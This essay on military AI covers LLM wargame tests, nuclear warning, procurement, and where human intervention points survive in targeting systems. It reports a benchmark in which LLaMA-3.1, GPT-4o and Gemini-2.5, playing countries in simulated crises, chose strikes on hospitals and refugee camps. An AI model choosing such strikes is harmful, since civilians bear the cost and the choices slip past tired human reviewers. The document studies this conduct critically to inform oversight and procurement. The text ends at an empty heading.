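Language models have entered military planning more recently. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American projects that use them to write courses of action, the alternative plans a staff presents to a commander. The most ambitious is Thunderforge, which the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit awarded in March 2025 to a team that includes Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. The unit wants it to draft plans and orders and to test courses of action in automated wargames, initially for the US commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. These are stated aims, and the developers say human oversight is part of the design.

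Drinkall tested how off-the-shelf models choose targets when they run a conflict themselves. In each simulation, one model played six unnamed countries in a 14-turn air crisis. Each turn, the model wrote out its reasoning for each country and could choose three actions for that country from a menu of 30, from diplomatic messages to air strikes. The menu included five civilian targets, such as a hospital and a refugee camp, and five dual-use targets, such as a power plant and a railway station. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

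| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 were the only pair of models with a statistically reliable difference in the number of civilian strikes. But GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5 were both reliably less likely than LLaMA-3.1 to make any civilian strikes. The region had no detectable effect on either measure. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing a level of legal and moral risk, which makes the purchase an intervention point.

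The averages hide how often each model struck civilians at all, which matters for review. Gemini-2.5 made about 27 civilian strikes, all in five of its 30 simulations, while LLaMA-3.1 made about 104 in 20 simulations. Both therefore averaged about five civilian strikes in the simulations where they struck civilians, and they differed mainly in how often they did so. A buyer who tried Gemini-2.5 in only five simulations would have had a 40 per cent chance of seeing no civilian strike.

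The choices also became more harmful as a crisis went on. Drinkall used historical cases to estimate the death toll of each civilian or dual-use strike, and the average rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. Staff who watched closely at the start and then relaxed would have been paying less attention when the choices were more harmful.

The benchmark is weak evidence about any real headquarters. Its menu offered a strike on a refugee camp as an ordinary option, which no military planning tool should do. No commander or lawyer could refuse a proposal in the simulation, and the expected death tolls rest on three past cases for each type of target. All three models are also now well behind the best available. But a reviewer in a real headquarters would also have to spot rare civilian strikes among many other proposals. With six countries each taking up to three actions in each of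 14 turns, a simulation contains up to 252 actions, so even LLaMA-3.1 proposed a civilian strike in only about one action in 73, which a tired officer could easily miss.

A real planning staff has time to review a model's draft, because drafting normally takes hours or days and nobody is killed until a commander issues orders. Language models can still narrow the room for intervention here because many later steps depend on their output. A model that writes the commander's options may settle which city the campaign goes through and which kinds of target matter most. Every later target nomination follows from those choices, and an analyst who checks one target perfectly has no reason to question them.

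### Nuclear warning and command

Nuclear command involves very few decisions, and nobody can reverse a launch. In the half-hour or less before a missile arrives, officers have to assess the warning, reach the leader and explain the options, over communications that an attack might already have damaged.

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missile launches. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, correctly reported a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew that the system was new. Ground radar then showed no missiles. The episode took minutes, and Petrov intervened effectively because he had knowledge that did not come from the satellites and was willing to rely on it.

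AI could help to combine data from satellites and radars, and might have recognised the sunlight. But nobody has data from a real nuclear attack with which to train or test such a system, and when attacks are so rare, most alarms will be false. If the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, and a system that never misses an attack raises a false alarm once in 10,000 days, about 99 of every 100 alarms will be false. An officer who had learned to trust the system because it worked on ordinary days would therefore probably be wrong to trust it when it raised an alarm.

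Some lawmakers have proposed banning AI from making nuclear launch decisions. Such a ban would keep a person at the final step but would not cover the systems that warn of an attack. If one system filtered the sensor data, estimated the chance of an attack and displayed the result to everyone from the duty officer to the head of state, any of them could still refuse to act, but none would have the grounds for doubt that Stanislav Petrov had in 1983, when he judged a Soviet missile warning to be false. Public evidence does not show that any nuclear power has built such a system, so the case for caution rests on how large the loss could be.

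### Logistics as a contrast

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that armed forces have underused decision support outside targeting. They want savings like the XVIII Airborne Corps's in other work that depends on large amounts of scattered data. One of their two main examples is artillery ammunition supply. Staff must forecast demand, find out what each unit has left, order more and arrange transport. Units report their stocks in documents that have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, and planners reconcile them by email, chat and telephone.

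Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect software that drafts these orders for a commander to review to be fairly easy to write. The main obstacle is access to the data that individual units hold.

People would keep far more control over logistics than over target nomination, even if software did most of the work. Planners have hours or days to make a decision, and they can redirect a driver by phone. Mistakes are also discovered quickly, because a battery that receives the wrong shells will report it the same day. The software's makers can count these reports and correct the program, whereas a force may never learn that it put the wrong man on a target list. Some logistics errors are still fatal, since a unit that runs out of ammunition under attack cannot wait for the next truck.

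Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco choose their examples by how much time and labour software could save. If military functions were ranked by how easily people can correct a mistake, logistics would also be near the top, and target nomination would be near the bottom.

### Comparison

Target nomination and strike planning have lost the most room for intervention, because people used to have days for this work and several sources of disagreement, and because almost every later step relies on the result. Swarms could lose as much if forces use them to attack. Air defence and nuclear warning leave less time to intervene, but most of that shortage predates current AI. The ratings below are judgments based on the evidence in this section, and those for swarms, command planning and nuclear warning rest more on reasoning than on observed use.

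| Function | Time available | Volume of decisions | Communications link | Reversibility | Later steps that rely on the output | Room lost to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominating and planning strikes on fixed sites | Days, unless commanders shorten it | Hundreds a day in Iran | Usually good before launch | Until launch | Nearly all | Very large |
| Nominating individuals | Days in principle; accounts from Gaza disagree | Thousands of names | Usually good before launch | Until launch | Nearly all | Very large if reports of brief reviews are right |
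| Air and missile defence | Seconds against missiles, minutes against slow drones | Low, then sudden bursts | Good, because the crew is close | None after impact | Few | Small, since automatic modes date from the 1980s |
| Drones with terminal guidance | Under a minute after the link fails | One target per drone | Lost to jamming | None after the link fails | None | Small if the drone keeps to the marked target, large if it can choose another |
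| Unmanned vessels | Minutes to hours | Low | Fair on the surface, poor under water | Until the attack, if an order can arrive | Few | Moderate; depends on what the vessel does without a link |
| Swarms | Seconds per drone | Dozens at once | Easy to disrupt | Partial, since a recall may not reach every drone | Many, because drones share observations | Potentially very large |
| Command planning with language models | Hours to days | Few plans with many parts | Rarely a limit | Until orders go out | The whole campaign | Potentially large |
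| Nuclear warning and command | 30 minutes at most | Extremely low | Essential, and at risk in an attack | None after launch | All | Unknown, with the gravest consequences |
| Logistics | Hours to days | High | Usually adequate | High until supplies run out | Some | Small |

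## How buying decisions fix or remove intervention points

A military buyer decides whether a drone that loses its target may pick another, and whether an analyst can open the footage behind a target nomination. It cannot control the speed of an incoming missile, which also limits human intervention. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) divide a typical military purchase into six phases: assessing needs, specifying technical requirements, looking for suppliers and inviting bids, evaluating the bids and selecting one, managing the contract and delivery, and reviewing the result. With AI, these phases often overlap and repeat because developers keep retraining the software.

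Armed forces designed their procurement process for hardware, and it can take decades. The American F-35 fighter began as a concept in the mid-1990s, and the first aircraft arrived in 2011. Representatives of the defence companies Palantir and Anduril told a British parliamentary committee that timelines for AI products run to weeks or months. Many governments now want to buy AI much faster, and every phase of the process contains steps they could shorten or skip.

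### Assessing the need

Before anyone has designed a system, a statement of need can settle how long people will have to intervene. Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 promises a "digital targeting web" by 2027, which will use AI to cut the time between detecting a target and striking it from hours to minutes.

The completion time that planners set for the targeting process largely determines how much checking human reviewers can do. Suppose the process now takes three hours, with staff spending two and a half hours moving data and waiting for each other, and half an hour checking the target. Software that eliminated all the moving and waiting would cut the total to 30 minutes without shortening the checks. To reach ten minutes, staff would also have to cut the checks by two-thirds or do several of them at once.

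Goussac and Boulanin want officials to ask at this stage whether the force needs AI at all and whether something simpler would do the same job. In the invented example, better data links between existing offices might save most of the two and a half hours. Britain's 2024 procurement model leaves room for such questions because it has experts challenge assumptions at the start of a programme. It also limits digital programmes to three years and equipment programmes to five. It does not explain how officials should apply Britain's commitments on responsible AI within those limits.

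A deadline can have a similar effect. In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, though purchases of this kind usually take several years. The initiative was inspired by Ukraine's cheap drones, and its systems also had to be cheap enough for the force to afford losing them. Congress can easily check whether the Pentagon has met a number and a date, but it is much harder for Congress to detect a weak abort function. If contracting took four months of an 18-month schedule and production took nine, five months would remain for design changes, trials and training. A team that discovered in the last of those months that operators could not recall a drone would have to miss the deadline or field the drone anyway.

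The Pentagon emphasised that Replicator would follow its existing policies on AI and autonomous weapons, including the approvals in Directive 3000.09. Goussac and Boulanin found no explanation in the public documents of how officials would apply those policies on such a short schedule.

### Writing the technical requirements

A requirement is a written, testable statement of what a purchased system must do. Suppliers build what the requirements specify, and a buyer can hardly refuse to pay for a system that meets all of them.

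Buyers can lose intervention points by forgetting to ask for them. A supplier asked for a target-approval screen may deliver one with only "approve" and "next" buttons. An officer could then skip a doubtful nomination but not hold it, and it might appear in a colleague's queue a minute later. Buyers can just as easily forget to require records. If the software does not save what each reviewer saw, the force cannot establish after a mistaken strike whether the reviewer ignored a warning or never received one, so it cannot tell which step to fix.

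The destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, which killed all 290 people on board, illustrates how much one missing requirement can matter. The Aegis combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking jet might. The display did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitude readings from different moments in their heads, on scratch paper or with a calculator, in the middle of a fight. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) traces the error to the 1970s, when RCA was developing Aegis for the US Navy.

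Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on ships with earlier versions of such systems during the Vietnam War, had pushed for a rate-of-change indicator. He recalls "literally screaming" at a superior about it. The Navy reviewed the requirements document only by reading it and attending one meeting of a few hours.

The captain of the Vincennes had the authority to hold fire, and about four minutes passed between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to shoot. The computer held the correct information but did not present it in a form that people could use under stress. An indicator might not have saved the aircraft, since the crew may also have been following the wrong track number. Still, adding one would have been a small design change in the 1970s, and operators could not make that change themselves in 1988.

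For its October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one current AI project each. The projects include tools that identify targets automatically, process surveillance data and support tactical decisions. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), respondents for four of the ten said that no requirements for their project matched the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" tenets, six principles from 2021 that cover areas including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring.

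Six respondents said their offices had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four said they had not. Those four offices may have safe systems or may not have looked for risks, so their answer is not necessarily more reassuring. Nine of the ten components had set up oversight bodies or begun to do so. The Pentagon was therefore creating these bodies even where it had not turned the principles into features that suppliers had to build.

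GAO warns that its sample of ten projects cannot show how common these problems are. The Pentagon had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026 and thought the true number was higher. Some of the ten were at an early stage, and a project that ignores the tenets could still have a good override button. The tenets are also not binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, explains in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that they come from a memo, "not a department instruction". The survey ran from June to August 2025, so it does not cover what happened after the Pentagon's leadership called for much greater speed in January 2026.

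### Looking for suppliers

The Pentagon found suppliers for Replicator through a commercial solutions opening, a type of tender that seeks commercial technology that could solve a particular problem. It uses agreements that avoid the lengthy federal acquisition rules. The buyer quickly gets a working product with an interface designed for other customers.

An interface designed for commercial users may hide what a military reviewer needs. A company selling pipeline inspection software will want its users to get through many images quickly, so it might show one confidence score per image and move low scores to another page. An inspector who misses a crack will probably get another chance next month, but an analyst using the same screen to look for missile launchers has good reason to see the low scores, the raw image and its date. The buyer can ask for these changes, but each one reduces the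 savings in time and money that made the product attractive. Ding notes that adapting commercial products to operators' feedback may be prohibitively expensive, although commercial firms also tend to have more experience of revising software with their users.

Ukraine has gone furthest in letting those users buy products themselves. Its government founded Brave1 in April 2023 to connect the armed forces with technology companies. Military units can now order directly from an online market of more than 1,000 products, including autonomous drones, ground robots and surveillance software. This solves a problem Jaffe could not, because the people who will use the controls choose the product. A unit that finds a drone's abort command unreliable can buy a different model.

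A unit may learn within days that a screen is confusing, but it cannot easily judge how often the software mistakes a civilian van for a military one, because measuring that takes hundreds of controlled trials. Products on Brave1 reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review first, but Goussac and Boulanin found few details of how it works. The Ukrainian government has said it does not intend to regulate AI in defence. A country under invasion has stronger reasons to accept the risk of using less-tested systems than governments at peace that copy the market, because its soldiers may die while they wait for a better-tested drone.

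### Choosing between bids

Suppliers compete on the criteria buyers use to choose between them. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, signed a memorandum on making the armed forces "AI-first". The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, will treat a supplier's ability to deploy its latest models within 30 days of their public release as "a primary procurement criterion" (Department of War, 2026). Another primary criterion is "model objectivity", which the memorandum associates with avoiding ideological tuning. The memorandum sets no comparable criterion for how easily a person can check or override the output.

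A newer model may make fewer mistakes, and Hegseth's complaint that the department cannot work with models "months or years old" is reasonable in a field that moves this fast. But a new model can also fail where the old one did not. In Drinkall's simulations, some models struck civilians far more often than others, which suggests how much could change when a force replaces one model with another behind the same interface.

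Thirty days may be enough to test for a rare but dangerous type of error, given enough people. If the error occurs once in 1,000 outputs, testers would need to examine about 3,000 outputs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. At six minutes each, that would take 300 hours, or a little over nine working days for four analysts. They would have to repeat the work for every new model, and for every type of error that needed different test cases. They would also learn only how often the software is wrong. Measuring whether officers notice the errors would require a separate trial involving officers.

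Britain has tried to make such comparisons routine. In November 2025 its defence ministry launched the AI Model Arena, a pilot platform that tests models against the ministry's own benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. This gives the ministry some evidence that does not come from suppliers, whose claims Goussac and Boulanin say no government should rely on. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* warns that industry leaders in the United States are gaining influence over how the government acquires, tests and oversees products in which they have a financial stake.

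### Contract and delivery

A contract determines what a supplier must deliver and what the buyer may do with it. Hegseth's memorandum gives officials 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. Suppliers could then no longer impose their own limits on lawful military uses. For example, a company that allowed its model to summarise intelligence but not to rank people as targets would have to drop the restriction or lose the contract.

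The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic concerned this kind of restriction. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes a disagreement over terms both sides had already accepted in an AI contract. The Pentagon responded with threats and punitive measures in January and February 2026. In late March, a federal district court declared those measures unlawful and blocked them with a preliminary injunction.

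There is a good argument for the Pentagon's position on contracts. Voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and a commander needs to know that a supplier won't object halfway through an operation. But a supplier may understand better than the buyer where its model is unreliable, and American policy does not require a person to approve each strike. Without the supplier's limits, the only remaining limits on lawful uses are the Pentagon's own policies, which it can rewrite.

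The result mattered much less for decision support. Anthropic publicly objected to fully autonomous weapons, among other things, but banning them would not have given the person who approves targets in Maven more time or better information.

According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, the presidential memorandum NSPM-11 requires national security agencies to use contract clauses ensuring that no company can block, disable, degrade or "materially modify" an AI system. Such a clause stops a supplier from switching a system off, even if the supplier has just discovered a serious fault. But it could also protect reviewers from an unannounced update that changes how the software ranks targets. If the supplier cannot modify the model on its own, an official has to accept each new version and can intervene effectively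 if there is time to test it. There may not be enough time, because each new model is due within 30 days of its release.

Delivery is also when the buyer tests whether the system works in realistic conditions. Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, alongside slow contracting and restrictions on data sharing. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. Hegseth said in a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks". In May 2025 he had already ordered the Pentagon's independent operational testing office to cut its staff by about half.

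Testing slows weapons development. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports a GAO finding that problems with test and evaluation partly explain why the Pentagon has failed to develop weapons rapidly. A force can save time by improving its test methods and hiring more testers, and still find faults before it uses the system. Waiving the test saves the same time, but the force then discovers faults during operations, if at all.

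A test that does take place can still reveal very little. Three weeks after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, congressional auditors published a review of Aegis that they had researched before the shootdown. Crews in the Navy's trials could work out roughly when a threat would appear, where it would come from and what type it would be. The range only allowed threats from a predictable area, and other aircraft left just before each test began. An Aegis crew could therefore pass without any practice in deciding whether an unexpected aircraft was a threat.

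### Reviewing the system in service

Many suppliers now offer AI as a service and keep updating the product, usually through a cloud platform, after the buyer has accepted it. The version in use a year later may differ considerably from the one that passed the tests. A force can notice a harmful change only if someone keeps measuring the results. In GAO's survey, respondents for seven projects said they would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know.

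The Pentagon has few people to follow up on those three. Its Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest. That is one person for every 126 of the 378 reported projects. A council of officials working on responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI remained unfinished. GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed, but had not made the changes by 22 October.

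A review can lead to switching the system off only if people can still do the work without it. If the XVIII Airborne Corps lost confidence in Maven, a targeting team of about 20 could not nominate targets nearly as fast by hand, and the corps would need many more trained analysts to maintain the pace. Without them, commanders would have to attack far fewer targets or keep using software they distrusted. The shortage of analysts also weakens the buyer's position when the contract comes up for renewal, because the supplier knows that the force cannot stop using the system.

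Practice without the software could preserve some of this ability, but the January memorandum discourages it. Officials will review the funding of exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate AI and autonomous capabilities". That review might well cover an exercise in which analysts build a target file by hand to make sure they still can. The memorandum also bases future funding mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects the mission. High usage could mean that officers find a tool valuable, or equally that they no longer have any other way to do the job.

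### When separately approved parts form a chain

Goussac and Boulanin point out that AI is usually a component of a larger system. A military may buy it inside a new vehicle, as an upgrade to an old one, or as software that serves several systems, and a different office may handle each purchase. Each part can then pass its own review without anyone examining what the parts do together.

In the following invented example, an army makes three purchases over three years.

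| Purchase | What it does | What its reviewers assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection software | Labels vehicles in drone footage | An analyst looks at the footage before nominating anything |
| Planning software | Matches nominated targets with weapons | Staff have already verified every target |
| Data link | Sends fire orders to artillery units | A planner has checked the coordinates and looked for civilians nearby |

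The reviewers of the detection software accept that it is wrong one time in ten because they expect an analyst to catch the mistakes. The reviewers of the planning software test it only with correct targets because they assume those are what it will receive. A technical team then connects the three products so that staff no longer have to copy data between them. Labels now go straight into strike plans, and one officer approves the finished plan. The analyst had looked at the footage only because someone had to type the nomination into another program, so connecting the products removed that check without anyone deciding to remove it. None of the three approvals was unreasonable at the time.

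Legal review may not catch the change either. The treaty obligation to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare does not define those terms, and Goussac and Boulanin note that some military AI may fall outside them. It is also unclear when an update makes existing software "new". Lawyers could correctly conclude that a labelling tool, a planning tool and a data link are not weapons, and never review the three in combination.

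Older systems have failed in this way without modern AI. When several Patriot radars operated close together in 2003 and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks", the paths of nonexistent ballistic missiles. Testers working with one radar would not have seen them. One reconstruction suggests that Aegis on the Vincennes automatically changed the airliner's track number to match one that another ship, the USS Sides, had entered, then gave the old number to an American aircraft landing on a carrier far away. A crew member who asked about the old number would have received accurate information about the wrong aircraft. Ding thinks Aegis should at least have alerted operators to the change.

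Hegseth's memorandum will make such combinations easier. It requires programme managers to buy modular systems with documented interfaces, so that other companies can connect or replace components without the original contractor's help. One of its flagship projects, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Modular design can improve human control because a buyer can replace a bad screen without replacing the whole system. A force could also use the same interfaces to add a second detection program from another supplier and send every disagreement between the two programs to an analyst. But nobody would think to ask for this unless someone was responsible for the whole chain.

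### The lock-in argument

The claim that purchases fix intervention points can be set out in four premises:

1. What a person can see, question and stop depends on the system's screens, data, records and communications links.
2. The buyer and the supplier settle most of these features before operators use the system.
3. Changing them later is slow or expensive, or needs the supplier's consent.
4. In the meantime, the force adapts its staff, training and schedules to the system it received.

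If all four are true, the people who use a system often cannot restore a missing intervention point, even when they know it is missing.

The first premise covers only some of what makes an intervention point effective, namely information and technical means. No order can restore footage that the software has deleted, but a commander can give a reviewer more time or the authority to refuse a target with a single order, without a supplier's agreement. The fourth premise matters because such an order can still be hard to carry out. A commander who has only 20 analysts and has promised strikes within ten minutes may find it almost as hard to slow down as to change the software.

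To support the second premise, Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions occur when designers develop the basic concept. The share may be lower for software that is retrained every few months. But retraining seldom changes the features that matter for human intervention, such as who receives the output and what evidence they can open.

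### Can a force fix the software later?

The third premise is the easiest to attack, since software is much easier to change than a ship. In August 2021 the US Air Force used a planning tool from Kessel Run, its own software unit, to schedule flights for the evacuation of Kabul, which moved more than 120,000 people in 17 days. There were more flights than the designers had planned for, and the tool began to fail intermittently. Within 12 hours the team had tested several repairs on a separate copy and applied them, with advice from users. An earlier modernisation programme, which Lockheed Martin won in 2006, had still involved users very little ten years after the Air Force set its requirements.

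Lock-in depends on how a force buys its software. Kessel Run could act quickly because the Air Force employed the engineers, controlled the code and had people on site who could talk to users. A force that rents a finished service has to ask the company for changes, and the company's other customers may want something else.

The Kabul problem was also unusually easy to notice, because users complain at once when a scheduling tool stops loading. If a filter discards footage of children entering a house, the screen looks normal and no user reports a fault. Ding adds that Kessel Run succeeded in one operation, where a failure might have left an aircraft without a tanker to refuel it. Fast updates work well for faults that operators can see, but they can also remove an intervention point as quickly as they restore one, for instance if users ask for fewer confirmation steps because they find them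 annoying.

Knowing about a fault does not guarantee a repair either. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The battery's computer lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew this and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted any crew would leave the computer on that long.

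Physical controls take longer to restore. In 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker off Singapore, and ten sailors died. Its crew had become confused about which station controlled the propellers. The ship had touch screens where older ships have mechanical throttles, and crews had been switching off the touch screen to avoid changing course by accident. Two years after the collision, the Navy announced that it would add physical throttles.

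### Slow buying and the Patriot

Haste is unlikely to be the main threat to human intervention, because slow procurement has also produced poor controls. The Navy announced the contract for the USS John S. McCain's navigation system in 2008, nine years before the ship's collision, and in all that time the designers did not consult the Navy's own experts on how people use machines. Aegis took even longer.

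The most thorough evidence for this objection comes from the Patriot air-defence system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a Patriot missile shot down a British Tornado aircraft and killed both crew members. Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery and destroyed it. Nobody was hurt. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. These three incidents made up a quarter of the system's 12 engagements in the war.

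A crew could refuse to fire but had little to base a refusal on. In the Tornado case, the crew had about one minute to decide. The equipment for distinguishing friendly aircraft from enemies worked badly, and the crew had few ways to contradict the system's classification. Of the five conditions, this intervention point met those for authority and a working control, but not those for adequate time and information.

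The weakness had already appeared in training exercises, and pilots disliked flying near Patriot batteries because the radars often locked on to them. Operational tests had shown that the system could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. The Army did not correct the fault or cover it in operators' training. In 2005 a Pentagon task force said it "remains puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to make a lasting repair.

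Ding attributes this to the "waterfall" method of buying, in which a project moves from requirements to design, development, testing and use, with little chance to go back. In 1985, Raytheon won a contract to modernise the Patriot's software. Operators tried the new software near the end of the project, when changing the basic design would have cost too much. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, recalls an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the interface because the money had already been spent. After the 2003 deaths, Army researchers set out to examine how alert the crews had been, and ended up tracing the problem through 20 years of development.

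This evidence refutes the idea that slow procurement protects human control, but it provides some of the best support for the second and third premises of the lock-in argument. Early choices about the Patriot's identification software still limited what a crew could do almost two decades later. Ding selected four American cases, three of them well-known accidents, so they cannot establish how often slow procurement has this result. Crew inexperience and the system's complexity also played a part. But the accidents suggest that a buyer should worry less about how long a programme takes than about whether operators can change the design while changes are still cheap.

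Fast procurement could make better use of operators' feedback. Hegseth wants to give operators AI early and gather their feedback "within days not years", which is close to what Ding recommends. But Ding is sceptical of the Pentagon's enthusiasm for flexible software development, because officials mostly promote it for efficiency and adopt it less than they claim. Quick feedback may also help less with target lists than it would have with the Patriot. Pilots and crews could tell that the Patriot's radar was locking on to friendly aircraft, so a quicker process would have had feedback to act on. An analyst who approves a wrong name from a target list may never find out, in which case the supplier won't either, even if it collects feedback every day.

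## The case for placing human control at the design stage

If analysts seldom learn which of their approvals were wrong, they may be unable to provide the protection an armed force expects from them. Some writers therefore favour design-stage control, in which people exercise judgment in advance through the limits, thresholds and interfaces they build into a system. Michael Santoro, who teaches management at Santa Clara University, argued for this approach in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point.

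### The white van

Santoro imagines a combat zone where troops know little about a reported threat except that intelligence has linked it to a white van. Any white van may carry explosives or be harmless, so soldiers have to judge it by how it moves, the time of day, how close it is to known threats and whether its behavior is unusual for the area. Santoro disputes the common view that someone on the spot must make these judgments. If the cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, Santoro argues, developers can in principle build them into a model. If the soldier is instead following a hunch formed under stress and fatigue, the hunch is a poor basis for killing anyone.

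The argument starts from the premise that human override is least reliable where people most want it. In traffic management, errors are visible, staff can revisit a decision and delay does little harm, so human oversight can work as a backstop. In combat, operators have little time, and nobody can reverse a strike. Operators also work from the same incomplete data as the system and can process far less of it. The experiments on human review give this premise some support. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, goes further and asks whether adding people to systems that run at machine speed makes those systems worse.

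Santoro's next premise concerns two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless van that the system labels hostile, and a false negative is a hostile van that it labels harmless. With the same information, reducing one kind of error means accepting more of the other. An article in War on the Rocks describes this kind of trade-off as both an ethical and a military judgment, because it assigns a value to lives as well as to the objective. Santoro wants it settled by doctrine, rules of engagement and politically accountable leaders. If each operator settled it individually, a driver's chance of survival would depend on how nervous the operator was.

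The force should therefore choose the balance before it deploys the system, and build it in so that the system applies it consistently. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as strange outputs or a drift in the pattern of attacks, and step in when they saw them. Santoro would keep people involved, but objects to using an operator as the main safeguard when that operator is under extreme time pressure and has no more information than the system.

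### Choosing the threshold

Suppose 1,000 white vans drive through a district in ten days and 20 of them are hostile. Software scores each van and flags those above a threshold.

| Threshold | Hostile vans flagged | Hostile vans missed (false negatives) | Harmless vans flagged (false positives) | Share of flagged vans that are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 18 | 2 | 98 | About 16% |
| Strict | 12 | 8 | About 10 | About 55% |

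The loose threshold flags six more hostile vans than the strict one and 88 more harmless ones, almost 15 for each extra hostile van. If the force attacked every flagged van, and each harmless van carried three people, it would kill 264 more civilians using the loose threshold. The loose threshold would save lives overall only if the six extra hostile vans would otherwise have killed more than 44 people each on average.

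Even the strict threshold would be indefensible as the sole basis for strikes, because almost half of the vans struck would be harmless. If a flag only prompts soldiers to stop the van at a checkpoint, the loose threshold looks better, because 98 harmless drivers lose a few minutes and only two hostile vans get through. Nobody can choose a threshold sensibly without knowing what the force will do with a flagged van. If a technical team later connected the checkpoint software to a weapon, a threshold that was reasonable for stopping vans would determine which ones were struck, even though nobody had changed it.

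A commander who has test results, legal advice and limits from political leaders should make this trade-off before the first van appears. The engineer who sets the threshold has no authority to make it, and an operator, who sees one van at a time, cannot see the error rates.

But the supplier can't fix the threshold in the factory, because the share of flags that are wrong depends on how common hostile vans are in each district. If a neighbouring district has only two hostile vans in 1,000, the strict threshold will flag about one hostile van and ten harmless ones, so about nine in ten flags will be wrong even though the software's error rates haven't changed. A buyer would do better to require an adjustable threshold, with senior leaders setting a minimum strictness and the commander choosing the setting for each operation. Santoro's argument allows for this, but the word "design" obscures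 how late some of the choices have to be made.

### When designers shape the approval

Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher who also works on auditing algorithms, questions final approval for a different reason in *What's Wrong with Wanting a “Human in the Loop”?* (2022). The paper discusses CODE, an American project in which one person supervises a group of drones. The supervisor appears to have three points at which to intervene, when drawing the box for the drones to search, confirming their targets and accepting the plan of attack. But developers test such systems together with their operators, and when operators wrongly reject the output, the developers change the display or the training until people accept it.

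In Davidovic's example, testers distrust a correct label whenever the target is near something that looks like a school bus but isn't one. Once the developers remove the misleading information, people rely on the software more often and get better results. An operator still approves each target, but the designers have already made approval likely. This supports Santoro's view that most control lies at the design stage. It also shows a danger in that view, because an operator with the edited display might not see a real school bus either.

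Davidovic also doubts that choosing a single target differs morally from describing a set of targets in advance, provided the information is equally good. An operator might decide to shoot a person in enemy uniform who is carrying a rocket launcher towards a friendly base, or could instead give those conditions to an automatic defence system. Davidovic would use whichever works better, and would still have a person confirm each target if that proved safer. *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) similarly calls it ethically problematic to reject autonomous weapons even if they would cause fewer civilian casualties than soldiers do.

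Both arguments depend on how a particular weapon performs, which only testing can establish. Equally good information is also hard to guarantee when time passes between the description and the shot, because the person with the rocket launcher may have since dropped it and raised both hands.

Annett and Giordano, who devised the "Losing the Loop" levels, also object to leaving human approval until late in the process. In *Synthesized Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, 2026), they argue that requiring approval at every earlier step as well would lose the speed that makes AI attractive. They would instead translate the commander's intent into the software.

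Annett and Giordano's model sorts an AI agent's behaviour by how quickly it should change. The commander's aims and policy limits change slowly, while reactions to local events change fast. A weighting function strengthens or weakens each kind of behaviour according to the mission, the acceptable risk and the conditions. The article reports no tests and does not show how an order such as "stay away from the market" would become a weight. In their articles for the National Defense University, they also include mandatory human-in-the-loop checks in the model, so they do not rely on built-in guidance alone.

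### What designers cannot foresee

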